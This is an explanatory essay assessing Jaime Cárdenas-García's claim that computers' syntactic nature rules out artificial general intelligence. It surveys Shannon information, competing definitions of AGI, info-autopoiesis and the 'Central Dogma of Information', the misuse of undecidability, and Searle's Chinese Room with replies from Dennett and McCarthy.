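# Whether the syntactic character of computers rules out artificial general intelligence

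## What "syntactic", "semantic" and "general intelligence" mean

According to one argument in the philosophy of information, everything people make, including speech, computers and programs, carries only syntactic information, which is ordered form that means nothing until a living being interprets it. On this view, computers can store, copy and rearrange these forms but can never give them meaning, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the intellectual range of a human being, is impossible.

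This form of the argument comes from Jaime Cárdenas-García, a mechanical engineer who writes on the theory of information. *The Central Dogma of Information* (Cárdenas-García, 2022) states it in full, and *Infoautopoiesis and Undecidability* (Cárdenas-García and Miller, 2026) applies it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The argument is related to the philosopher John Searle's older claim that manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them.

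The question depends mostly on three terms, each of which has more than one use. "Syntactic" is the most confusing because logicians, communications engineers and Cárdenas-García use it for quite different things.

### Three things called syntactic

In logic and computer science, formal syntax means rules that operate on symbols by their shape alone, whatever the symbols stand for. A toy system with a single rule is enough to show this. From a line of the form X ▷ Y, together with a line that consists of X alone, one may write down Y. Suppose the starting lines are these:

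1. K
2. K ▷ M
3. M ▷ T

Lines 1 and 2 give M by the rule, and M together with line 3 gives T. A person or a machine can do this without a mistake and without knowing what K, M and T are, and the derivation works just as well if the letters stand for nothing. We can also read ▷ as "if the one, then the other". If K is "it rained overnight", M is "the street is wet" and T is "the tyres will slip", the derivation becomes a warning to drivers. If K is "this number is divisible by 12", M is "it is divisible by 6" and T is "it is divisible by 3", the same marks in the same order become a piece of arithmetic.

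Meaning matters only when someone asks whether the result is true. If ▷ meant "or", the rule could produce a false line from true ones, since "K or M" can be true while M is false. The shapes alone don't determine which reading is right.

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had a different problem. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted to know how to reproduce at one end of a line, exactly or nearly, a message that someone had selected at the other end. The designer of the line cannot know which message will come, so the equipment has to cope with every message that might. What matters is therefore the range of possibilities and how likely each one is. If a source produces symbols independently with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the average information per symbol, which Shannon called the entropy, is

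$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. One of Shannon's example sources emits five letters with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which works out at about 2.12 bits per letter. With all five letters equally likely the figure would be about 2.32, because the next letter would be harder to predict.

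Shannon also used the teletype, a machine with 32 symbols. If all 32 are equally likely, each has probability 1/32, and the formula gives exactly 5 bits per symbol. The message BRING WATER has 11 symbols, counting the space, so it comes to 55 bits. The string QXJVK ZPLMW has the same length and also comes to 55 bits. Each is one of the same $2^{55}$ possible messages, and the calculation doesn't take into account that the first is a request and the second is nonsense.

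English uses some letters more often than others, but correcting for this makes the number an even worse guide to meaning. Shannon put the frequency of E in English at 0.12 and of W at 0.02, so an E carries about 3.1 bits and a W about 5.6. By this measure, the rubbish contains more information than the request for water because it is full of rare letters.

The mathematician Warren Weaver wrote the best-known explanation of the theory, *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Weaver, 1949). He warned readers not to confuse information with meaning. He also explained that, strictly, the measure applies to the whole situation of choice and not to a single message, which people often forget. If the only two options are the text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes", and they are equally likely, choosing between them involves one bit, whichever the sender picks.

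Shannon wrote that messages frequently have meaning, but that their meaning is irrelevant to the engineering problem. Weaver applied Shannon's scheme to ordinary conversation, with the speaker's brain as the source and the listener's brain as the destination. So Shannon's mathematics can correctly describe a system whose parts have meanings without mentioning those meanings. Concluding that something has no meaning because it can be measured in bits requires an extra premise, which Shannon doesn't supply.

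Cárdenas-García uses "syntactic" in another sense. For him syntactic information is "synonymous with ordered material structure and artificial creation". It includes speech and writing, but also sculptures, musical instruments, stone tools and machines. He connects these through the Latin verb *informare*, to give form to something, since a speaker gives form to air much as a toolmaker gives form to stone. He also equates syntactic information with Shannon information, although Cárdenas-García and Miller at one point call the latter "a metaphor for all human creations", which is a much looser connection. To count as syntactic information, the order must have been produced by a living being, so a snowflake doesn't qualify even though it is ordered.

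A stone hand axe shows how different these ideas are. Somebody shaped it for a purpose, so it is syntactic information in Cárdenas-García's usage. It has no formal syntax, since it contains no symbols and nobody has rules for deriving one axe from another. It also has no definite number of bits until someone specifies a set of alternatives. If a visitor is equally likely to point at any axe in a museum drawer, choosing this one conveys three bits when the drawer holds eight axes and four when it holds sixteen.

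A working computer, however, is syntactic in all of these senses. People built it, engineers measure its data traffic in bits, and its programs are formal rules. That is probably why people so easily shift from one sense to another when discussing computers.

### Meaning, original and derived

Semantic information is information that means something to the system that has it. Writers disagree about what that requires, and some use the term in a weaker sense. Shannon, in passing, counted a message as having meaning if it refers to, or is correlated by some system with, physical or conceptual things. This requirement is easy to meet, and it does not specify to whom the message is meaningful. For Weaver, the semantic problem was how closely the receiver's interpretation matches what the sender intended, which requires an interpreter at each end.

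Cárdenas-García starts from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's definition of information as "a difference which makes a difference". In his account, living beings produce semantic information internally from sensory signals to meet their needs, a process he calls info-autopoiesis. This is the most demanding of the three accounts. It also makes being alive part of the definition, so it excludes machines regardless of how they work.

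Philosophers have a distinction that avoids building in the answer. A thing has derived meaning if it means something only because someone assigns that meaning to it. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because English speakers use those marks that way, and under another convention the same marks could be about coal. A state has original meaning if it means something for the system itself, without anyone assigning it. When the shopper remembers at the front door that there is no milk left, that thought is about milk too, but nobody had to lay down a convention for it. (Philosophers also say "original intentionality" or "intrinsic intentionality", where intentionality is their word for being about something.)

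The usual argument that some meaning must be original is that there would otherwise be an infinite regress. If the shopper's thought also got its meaning from an interpreter, the interpreter's thoughts would need another interpreter, and so on.

The knowledge needed to read symbols can also be lost. Cárdenas-García and Miller give the example of Egyptian hieroglyphs. The carvings kept their shapes, but the chain of people who knew how to read them ended, and modern readers could not decipher them until the discovery of the Rosetta Stone, with its bilingual text.

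In these terms, the argument against AGI requires that a computer's states have at most derived meaning. Its supporters cannot establish this simply by pointing out that people make computers, because a thing's origin is different from what its meaning depends on now. Perhaps everything people make has at most derived meaning, but that needs a separate argument.

### Two ways to define general intelligence

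AGI has no agreed definition, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes. The important distinction here is between definitions by performance, which depend only on what a machine can do, and definitions by understanding, which also require it to grasp what it is doing.

Both senses of the term appeared early. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud's description is about performance, but a 2007 book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, the first to have the term as its title, described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" as well as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

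The most exact performance definition is that of Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and responds with actions. In symbols, the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

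Here $\mu$ is one environment, such as a game or a puzzle, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

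Breadth raises the sum. Legg and Hutter reason that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would rank below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked in the past, because the crude program can learn a little about almost anything, while Deep Blue can only play chess. The measure gives a degree of intelligence but sets no threshold for AGI. Nobody can calculate it exactly, since no algorithm computes $K$ in general. It is still useful in theory. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, defines progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical score on it.

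Later definitions compare systems with humans instead of measuring them across the abstract environments. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed Levels of AGI, which grades systems by performance and generality, with autonomy as a further dimension. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Generality includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for clarification. The grading does not consider how a system achieves any of this.

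*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The definition covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. These abilities include general knowledge, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and speed, and each contributes a tenth of the total score. The definition excludes specialised economic know-how and physical skills such as dexterity. It includes reading comprehension, but a machine earns credit for this by performing comprehension tasks correctly, and the definition does not separately require understanding.

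Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more recent framework in March 2026. It also has ten components, including attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. Testers give a system and a large, representative sample of adults the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the share of people the system outperforms on each component. This produces a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses. The team deliberately left open how the system produces its answers.

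Definitions by understanding require that a machine's internal states mean something to the machine itself. High scores on a set of tasks might be evidence of this, but they don't satisfy the definition by themselves. Some writers use a different name for what these definitions describe. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) uses "AGI" for broad capability and "strong AI" for a machine that also has intrinsic mental states, intentionality and subjective experience.

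The same machine can count as intelligent under one kind of definition but not the other. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold any conversation by finding each reply in a gigantic look-up table. It seems not to be intelligent under a definition that requires understanding. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine highly intelligent, however it worked, if the table really did let it succeed across a huge range of environments. They argue that if understanding improves performance, their measure already partly captures it. If it makes no measurable difference, they do not see how to define it or why a builder of machines should worry about its absence. That is a reasonable policy for an engineer, but it does not show that understanding is nothing more than performance. Legg and Hutter concede that consciousness and similar properties may exist even if they are irrelevant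 to their goal.

Cárdenas-García's wording has shifted between these targets. In 2022 he ruled out "sentient" AGI, which would require feeling as well as general ability. In 2026 he and Miller dropped the word "sentient" and listed AGI with magic and synthetic life as things people may be unable to make, though they allowed that many interesting applications of AI remain possible.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on which senses it uses at each step. "Computers are syntactic" is beyond dispute if it means that people made them and gave them their order. "Whatever is syntactic has no meaning of its own" is most plausible for formal syntax, where the derivation of T needed no meaning. It is far from obvious for made things in general, and Shannon's theory neither supports nor undermines it. If AGI has to understand what it does, the conclusion follows from those two steps, provided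 "syntactic" has the same sense in both. If AGI is defined by performance, the conclusion also requires the premise that a machine without meanings of its own must fail at something people can do.

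## The argument that everything people make is syntactic

Cárdenas-García bases his claim about computers on a theory of where information comes from. He thinks that living beings produce all of it, and that their surroundings contain none except what they have put there. He calls this process info-autopoiesis, after autopoiesis (from the Greek for "self" and "production"), a term that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used for the way living things keep producing themselves. Varela thought biologists could describe this self-production without mentioning information, but Cárdenas-García makes information central to his account of life.

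### How living beings produce information

The theory starts from Bateson's phrase "a difference which makes a difference". *Form, Substance, and Difference* (Bateson, 1970) gives the example of a man felling a tree with an axe. The shape of the cut makes a difference to the man's retina, which makes a difference to his brain, and so on through the signals to his muscles and the flight of the axe, back to the cut. Bateson argued that explaining the man's behaviour requires following the whole circuit.

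Cárdenas-García (2023), in *Info-Autopoiesis and the Limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the same example and interprets the two "differences" in the phrase separately. The first is an objective change that is large enough and slow enough for a sense organ to detect. The second is subjective and arises when the organism interprets the change as relevant to one of its needs, either physical, like food, or relational, like company. Information exists only at this second stage. The cut in the tree is information for the woodcutter because he wants firewood, but it may not be information for someone walking past.

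He also requires that the difference matter to a living being, a condition that Bateson's phrase doesn't contain. Bateson's circuit includes the axe and the tree as well as the man, and the phrase by itself doesn't exclude a circuit with no living part. When a room cools, the metal strip in an old thermostat bends and closes a switch, the boiler starts, and the room warms up again. Each difference makes another difference. Anyone who wants to deny that the thermostat has information needs the extra condition, and much of the later argument depends on it.

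The process itself is a loop of sensation, information and action:

1. The environment bombards the organism with physical and chemical signals, which Cárdenas-García calls noise.
2. The sense organs convert some of these into electrical signals.
3. The organism turns the signals that bear on its needs into semantic information.
4. It acts on its surroundings.
5. Its senses pick up the result, which stands out from the noise because the organism expected it, and the loop starts again.

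The woodcutter's target moves as the cut deepens, and he gets better at felling trees with practice. The loop therefore does more than return the organism to a fixed state, unlike sweating, which returns the body to its normal temperature.

In 2022 Cárdenas-García drew step 3 as a control circuit. A single sensor represents the millions in a real body. Its signal goes to a comparator, which combines it with a feedback signal and a feedforward signal and outputs a difference, or error, $e$. The feedback and feedforward signals are $e$ multiplied by factors $k_{fb}$ and $k_{ff}$, which depend on the organism's needs. A switch lets the organism act only if $e$ exceeds a threshold.

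A made-up case shows what the needs contribute. Suppose the comparator adds the feedforward signal to the sensory signal $s$ and subtracts the feedback. Then

$$e = s + k_{ff}\,e - k_{fb}\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{s}{1 + k_{fb} - k_{ff}}$$

Suppose the smell of food produces a signal $s = 2$, and the threshold is 3. In a well-fed animal with $k_{fb} = 1$ and $k_{ff} = 0$, the error is 1, which is below the threshold, so the animal stays where it is. In a hungry animal with $k_{fb} = 0.5$ and $k_{ff} = 1$, the same smell gives an error of 4, which is above the threshold, so the animal goes looking for the food.

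An engineer could build this circuit from a few cheap parts, so the circuit alone can't distinguish an organism from a machine. The distinction has to come from the needs, because an animal's needs are its own, while the machine's settings were chosen by an engineer. Whether a machine could have needs of its own is therefore a serious question for the theory, and drawing a comparator doesn't answer it.

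Cárdenas-García also sets a low bar for semantic information in living things. In the 2023 article, he argues that a newborn searching for the nipple produces it without having to know that she is hungry. He argues that dormant spores of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* produce it too. These partly dried-out cells can lie inactive for years but still respond to brief favourable signals in their surroundings, and they come back to life after enough of them. He says this is precisely what he means by info-autopoiesis. A spore has no brain and presumably no thoughts, so "semantic" here means much less than it does when people talk about understanding a sentence.

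Human beings have a richer version of internal information. Cárdenas-García divides it into a personal kind, which includes feelings, and an impersonal kind, which people build up by generalising from experience. For example, someone who has cut a finger on one sharp object comes to expect all sharp objects to cut. Both kinds are semantic and private. To share them, people have to speak, write, gesture or make something, and whatever they produce is syntactic.

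### The Central Dogma of Information

The Central Dogma of Information is the claim that this last step runs in only one direction. Its shorter wording is "once semantic information has got into syntactic information it can't get out again". Cárdenas-García modelled it on the central dogma of molecular biology, which Francis Crick put forward in the 1950s and which holds that once information has got into a protein it can't get out again.

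By information Crick meant a sequence. Cells copy the sequence of DNA into RNA, and they use the sequence of RNA to put the amino acids of a protein in order. Crick held that no cell uses the sequence of a protein to determine the sequence of another protein, of RNA or of DNA. Cárdenas-García lines up the two cases like this:

| In a cell | In a person |
|---|---|
| Cell signals | Sensory signals |
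| DNA | Info-autopoiesis |
| RNA | Semantic information |
| Protein | Syntactic information |

The dogma also rules out three transfers on the human side. Syntactic information cannot produce more syntactic information except through human action, and it cannot produce semantic information or info-autopoiesis. He adds that a single counterexample would refute the dogma, just as Crick had written that one cell capable of any of the forbidden transfers would shake molecular biology.

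The analogy is weaker than it looks, because nobody can trace semantic information from one place to another the way biologists can trace sequence information. Biologists can read the sequences of proteins and nucleic acids and check whether one determines the other. They checked the step from RNA back to DNA, which Crick's early sketch showed as a tentative possibility, and found that it happens.

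The argument also has a problem with its biology. Cárdenas-García's example is a prokaryote, and he describes its DNA as an organ that makes meaning inside the nucleus while proteins form outside it. But prokaryotes, such as bacteria, have no nucleus, so they lack the border between inside and outside that he needs. Also, the molecules that copy DNA into RNA are proteins. If proteins correspond to syntactic information, then syntactic products do much of the cell's meaning-making, which the dogma is supposed to forbid.

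Cárdenas-García's dogma could still be true, but the analogy with Crick's is too poor to make it more credible. He presents it as a postulate. He explains his choice of the word "dogma" with a dictionary definition that includes "without adequate grounds", and he hopes that it will provoke argument.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from his papers, the case against AGI comes to this:

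1. Information exists only for living beings, who produce it themselves.
2. Whatever living beings put into the world is syntactic, and it needs a living interpreter before it means anything.
3. Computers and their programs are things that people have put into the world.
4. Nothing syntactic can produce semantic information.
5. General intelligence requires producing semantic information.

Therefore no computer can have general intelligence.

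The conclusion does follow if the terms keep the same sense throughout. Nobody disputes premise 3. The others need more attention.

Cárdenas-García, Miller and Baluška (2025) give the fullest defence of premise 1 in *Information Is Not a Third Fundamental Quantity of the Universe*. They argue against the idea that information is a basic ingredient of the world alongside matter and energy. They quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that information is neither matter nor energy; the information theorist Tom Stonier, who made it an axiom that information is a basic property of the universe; and the physicist John Wheeler, whose slogan "it from bit" meant that every physical thing ultimately derives from answers to yes-or-no questions. They object that these writers assume such a quantity exists and never show that it does.

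That is a reasonable complaint about Stonier's axiom, but information could exist without living beings and still not be a basic ingredient of the universe. The number of rings in a tree trunk corresponds to the tree's age whether or not anyone counts them, and this correspondence is no more a third ingredient of the universe than the tree's height is. Cárdenas-García and colleagues also count the philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientist Christof Koch among their opponents, citing passages where each says only that brains or other systems get information from their environment. That claim doesn't depend on Wheeler's "it from bit", so refuting Wheeler doesn't refute it.

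Cárdenas-García could reply that the rings only become information when somebody counts them. He can use the word that way, but premise 1 is then only a decision about vocabulary, and we can't infer from it what a machine is able to do.

Premise 2 is called "Syntactic Touch". In *Syntactic Touch*, Cárdenas-García (2024) compares humanity to King Midas, who asked the god Dionysus to let him turn everything he touched into gold and then found that he could no longer eat or drink. In the same way, Cárdenas-García argues, people turn everything they touch into syntactic information and can't stop doing so. The premise has to be restricted to things that people design or shape, because people also bring children into the world, and children plainly understand things. Cárdenas-García presumably intends this restriction, but it leaves open why designing something should deprive it of a capacity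 that growing it would not.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. In 2022 Cárdenas-García supported it partly with examples of inert objects. He argued that a written text cannot act on its own to create a different text, and said the same of every other human artefact. He wrote that computers and software act only because people do. Yet in the same article he accepted that machines can generate syntactic information without any meaning-making, within limits set by their designers.

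So he accepts that machines produce new texts and claims only that every such machine has a human being somewhere in its history. This is true of every artefact by definition, and it doesn't show what an artefact can do once it is running. For example, people build aeroplanes purely by shaping and joining materials, and the finished aeroplanes can still fly.

His other support for premise 4 is the Central Dogma, but people regain meaning from syntactic things all the time. Suppose a baker writes down a recipe and dies, and fifty years later a granddaughter uses it to bake the same bread. On an ordinary understanding, the baker put meaning into the marks on the page and the granddaughter got it back out. Cárdenas-García knows about such cases but doesn't consider them exceptions. In his account, the granddaughter takes in light from the page, and her own info-autopoiesis produces new semantic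 information from it. Another reader might find a different meaning in the same words.

Perhaps that is the right description of reading. But the dogma then means only that syntactic information can't lead to semantic information unless a living being interprets it. Premises 2 and 4 already claimed this, so the dogma gives someone who doubts premise 4 no further reason to accept it.

The dogma is fairly plausible on a weaker reading, namely that a reader never recovers the writer's exact thought because no reader has the same memories and needs as the writer. But this is equally true of people, who understand one another anyway. If the granddaughter can understand without recovering the exact thought, imperfect recovery can't be why a computer fails to understand.

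Premise 5 does not appear explicitly in the papers. The 2023 article goes directly from the claim that AI is syntactic to its conclusion about AGI. The link is only implied, for instance where Cárdenas-García (2024), in *Reply to Damaševičius*, attributes our inability to achieve AGI to our inability to make things that produce semantic information. Defining AGI by understanding supplies the link, provided that "semantic information" means the kind that understanding requires rather than the kind a spore has. If AGI is defined by performance, the link remains a factual claim that needs evidence.

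One of his own comparisons gives reason for caution about that factual claim. In the 2023 article, Cárdenas-García points out that planes are not birds, although the same aerodynamic principle underlies the flight of both, and argues that engineers need to find the principle behind human intelligence before they can reproduce it. But planes fly without feathers, muscles or any wish to get somewhere, so a critic could equally use the comparison to suggest that machines might match what intelligence achieves without much of what goes on in an organism.

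The strength of the conclusion also varies. Cárdenas-García's *The Limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, a preprint from April 2023, says that the syntactic nature of AI "would seem to put a damper on" the prospects for AGI. The article published the following month repeats this cautious wording but also states flatly that AGI is not achievable. The 2024 reply calls AGI "not achievable, no matter the effort" and, a few paragraphs later, "highly improbable". In 2026 Cárdenas-García and Miller return to the "damper" wording.

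These claims are different. If nothing syntactic can ever produce semantic information, and general intelligence requires such information, then AGI is impossible, not just improbable. The softer wording would make sense if Cárdenas-García doubted one of the premises, but he doesn't say which one.

### The challenge to find a counterexample

Robertas Damaševičius, who works on computer systems at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, responded to the 2023 article in the same journal with *Comment on Cárdenas-García* (2024). He was mostly complimentary. He welcomed the challenge to optimism about AGI and thought ideas from biology might lead to better AI. But he called the framework speculative because it relied on philosophical argument, without experiments or computer models. He also complained that key terms, including "info-autopoiesis" itself, lacked clear operational definitions,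 which would tell other researchers how to detect or measure what the terms describe. He thought the framework was too far removed from mainstream machine learning research to influence it.

His remedy was to build computer models of info-autopoiesis, with feedback loops like those in organisms, and see how well they learned and made decisions.

Cárdenas-García replied that this misunderstood the project. Info-autopoiesis is supposed to show that nobody can build AGI, not how to build it, so comparing the performance of "info-autopoietic AI systems" would make no sense. He is right about that, and much of the comment does treat his theory as a design proposal. But he also called the demand for rigorous empirical studies irrelevant. His theory describes how organisms deal with their surroundings and connects this to Shannon's successful theory of communication, and he asked what other testing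 it could need. Shannon's theory leaves meaning aside, though, so its success is not evidence for an account of where meaning comes from.

In the reply, Cárdenas-García also compared his diagram of an organism with the computer scientist Yann LeCun's design for autonomous AI, which has modules for perceiving and acting on the world. He remarked that both show the same general relationship between an actor and its environment. LeCun expected this approach to lead to AGI within about ten years, while Cárdenas-García thinks AGI will never be achieved. But if the organism and the AI design do share the same general structure, that structure can't be what distinguishes something that makes meaning from a machine.

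He then challenged Damaševičius to identify one syntactic creation by human beings that can generate semantic information. If one exists, he wrote, info-autopoiesis loses its validity.

Cárdenas-García deserves credit for stating a condition under which he would be wrong, but it is hard to know what would meet it. According to the 2023 article, internal information is inaccessible from outside, and nobody has access to another person's innermost thoughts. Suppose an engineer claims that a machine produces semantic information. The machine's description of what it understands would be syntactic, and so would any measurements the engineer took of its internal states. Cárdenas-García makes the same point about patients in a coma when he says that instruments recording from their brains can produce only syntactic information, which a human being then has to interpret.

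He still grants semantic information to the patients, as well as to newborn babies and bacterial spores. The evidence for the spores is that they respond to signals, add them up and act at a suitable moment. If such behaviour is good evidence, then the behaviour of machines should at least be admissible, and many machines do far more complicated things than a spore. Otherwise, his reason for including spores must be simply that they are alive.

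The second answer seems closer to his view. When biologists used living cells to make assemblies that could replicate, he classed the results as info-autopoietic beings acting on their own terms, so they didn't count as syntactic creations with semantic abilities. Under that rule nothing can meet the challenge, because living candidates don't count as syntactic creations and nonliving ones lack semantic information by definition.

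Damaševičius's request for operational definitions matters most here. To satisfy it, Cárdenas-García would need to specify some feature other than being alive that accompanies semantic information, and then show that no machine could have it. He wouldn't need to build an AI system. Without such a feature, critics' failure to produce a counterexample is not evidence for premise 4.

### Is the limit a case of undecidability?

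In their 2026 paper, Cárdenas-García and Miller describe the limit in mathematical terms, suggesting that making an AGI may be an undecidable problem. Mathematicians can prove undecidability, so this would be a much stronger result than a philosophical argument.

A decision problem consists of a set of inputs and a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether a given whole number is prime. An algorithm decides the problem if, for every input, it eventually stops with the right answer. The problem is undecidable if no such algorithm exists. Mathematicians define an algorithm precisely as a procedure that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry out. Cárdenas-García and Miller give essentially this definition.

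The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on given data. Suppose a program H always gave the correct answer. Someone could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own text as data. D goes into an endless loop if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no".

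When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so no program can always answer correctly. Once one problem is known to be undecidable, mathematicians can show that others are too by reduction, which means proving that any algorithm for the new problem would also provide one for the halting problem.

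Cárdenas-García and Miller offer neither a direct proof nor a reduction. They treat making an artefact as a problem with inputs, an algorithm and outputs, and call such a problem undecidable or uncomputable "if we are unable to find an algorithm" for it, which differs from their own definition. Nobody in 1700 could find a way to build an aeroplane, but that didn't make the problem of building one undecidable. They make a similar mistake when they describe communication over a noisy line as potentially undecidable. Noise makes errors more likely, but that doesn't mean no algorithm exists.

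The question "Can people build an AGI?" can't be undecidable in the technical sense, because it is a single question. If one program prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which, so an algorithm for the question exists. A problem can be undecidable only if one algorithm has to handle infinitely many inputs.

A more promising candidate is the problem of deciding, for any possible design, whether it produces semantic information. This problem might well be undecidable, if someone could define semantic information precisely enough to state it. But its undecidability wouldn't show that AGI is impossible. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, yet programmers routinely write programs that do. Similarly, plenty of designs could produce meaning even if no general method could identify which ones do.

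### Life, science and the simulation argument

Cárdenas-García draws conclusions from premise 4 that go well beyond computers. One concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which raises the possibility that we live in a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilisation. In 2022 Cárdenas-García called this "demonstrably false". He argued that computations are syntactic whoever performs them, and so couldn't create beings like us, who have semantic information.

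The reasoning is valid if premise 4 covers every possible builder, including beings we know nothing about. But Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program could have a mind, which premise 4 contradicts. Cárdenas-García has therefore identified what he and Bostrom disagree about, but hasn't shown that Bostrom is wrong.

He also concludes that people will never create life. He argues that physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics are syntactic because people made them, and that syntactic creations can explain only other syntactic things. It follows, in his view, that science can't fully account for life and that all attempts to make life by chemistry "are doomed to failure". The work on synthetic cells casts doubt on this prediction.

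If that reasoning were sound, it would also apply to info-autopoiesis, a theory that Cárdenas-García sets out in words and diagrams to explain life and meaning. He can't consistently hold both that syntactic creations explain only syntactic things and that his own papers explain how organisms make sense of the world. The mistake seems to be assuming that a property of a description also belongs to what it describes, or to what people can do with it. For example, a recipe consists of words, but a cook can use it to make food.

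The origin of life makes the position even harder to defend. Most biologists think the first living things arose from non-living chemistry, with no person involved. Cárdenas-García is sceptical of the explanations so far, and asks how the first molecules could have become part of a cell and what would have motivated this. But if life did begin this way, matter that produced no semantic information began to produce it once it was organised in the right way. He would have to say that the same molecules in the same arrangement would lack this ability if a chemist had put them together, and nothing in the five premises explains why the chemist's involvement would matter.

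## Whether manipulating symbols can amount to understanding

The idea that nothing syntactic can produce meaning is older than Cárdenas-García's papers. John Searle, its best-known defender, applied it only to formal syntax, while Cárdenas-García's premise covers everything people make. Searle thought a man-made machine could think if it duplicated the relevant workings of a brain, and denied only that running a program could be enough by itself. So even if Searle is right, Cárdenas-García's broader premise needs a separate argument.

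### The Chinese Room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and leaves in a rage without paying. People who hear this assume he didn't eat the hamburger, although they aren't told this. Schank's program could draw the same conclusion because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand stories. Searle had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

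To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, and English rules for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another and for handing certain symbols back. He identifies each symbol only by its shape. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

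The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. They find his answers in both languages equally good, but he understands only the English. Since he can run the program without understanding Chinese, Searle concludes that running it can't be enough for understanding Chinese.

Better software would not answer Searle's Chinese room argument, because a person could in principle follow any set of formal rules by hand. But Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so the thought experiment gives no reason to expect a machine without understanding to fail at any task. It is relevant to AGI only if AGI is defined by understanding rather than performance.

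### The formal version

By the 1980s Searle was presenting the room as an illustration of a short argument. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes the argument in order to reject every step of it. (Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, was Searle's most persistent critic.) In slightly simpler words, it goes like this:

- (A) Programs are purely formal, that is, syntactic.
- (B) Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not sufficient for it.
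- (C) Minds have contents: their thoughts are about things.

Therefore having a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Premise B is very plausible if "syntax" means only the rules, because the rule that derived T from K works equally well whether the symbols are about slippery tyres or divisible numbers.

Dennett thinks much of B's appeal comes from picturing a program on a shelf. That program can't add 2 and 2, but one running on a fast machine with sensors and motors can do a great deal. He also questions A, since a program isn't purely formal if its definition includes details of how a machine embodies it. He points out that lawyers were already arguing about whether to treat programs as patentable devices or as texts.

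Searle answers that any ability a running machine has beyond carrying out formal steps doesn't come from its program. The same program could run on a system of water pipes. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If silicon chips have some power that the toilet paper lacks, the program can't be its source, because both run the same program.

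That seems right, but it makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. The argument shows at most that nothing understands *solely* because it runs a certain program. Searle accepts that brains, which do understand, also run programs, in the sense that some program correctly describes them. So running a program is no evidence that something lacks understanding. To conclude that computers don't understand, Searle must add to A, B and C the claim that nothing else about computers, such as their speed or their connections to their surroundings, supplies what the program leaves out.

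### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

Searle had tried out the example on AI researchers, and he answered their most common objections in the 1980 article. According to the systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

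Searle responded by supposing that the man memorises all the rules and symbols and does the work in his head, so that he could even do it outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

The computer scientist John McCarthy, in a *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), liked this version of the story because it describes something computers do all the time. The man is running an interpreter, a program that carries out another program, and what is true of the host need not be true of the program it runs. For example, when a laptop imitates a 1980s games console, the imitation console can run out of memory while the laptop has plenty to spare, even though everything in the console is in the laptop. Similarly, the man might tell a visitor in English that he hates fish, then answer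 a Chinese question with symbols that praise it, without knowing that he had contradicted himself. Asking him what he understands tells us about the English speaker, but it doesn't settle whether there is also someone else there who understands Chinese.

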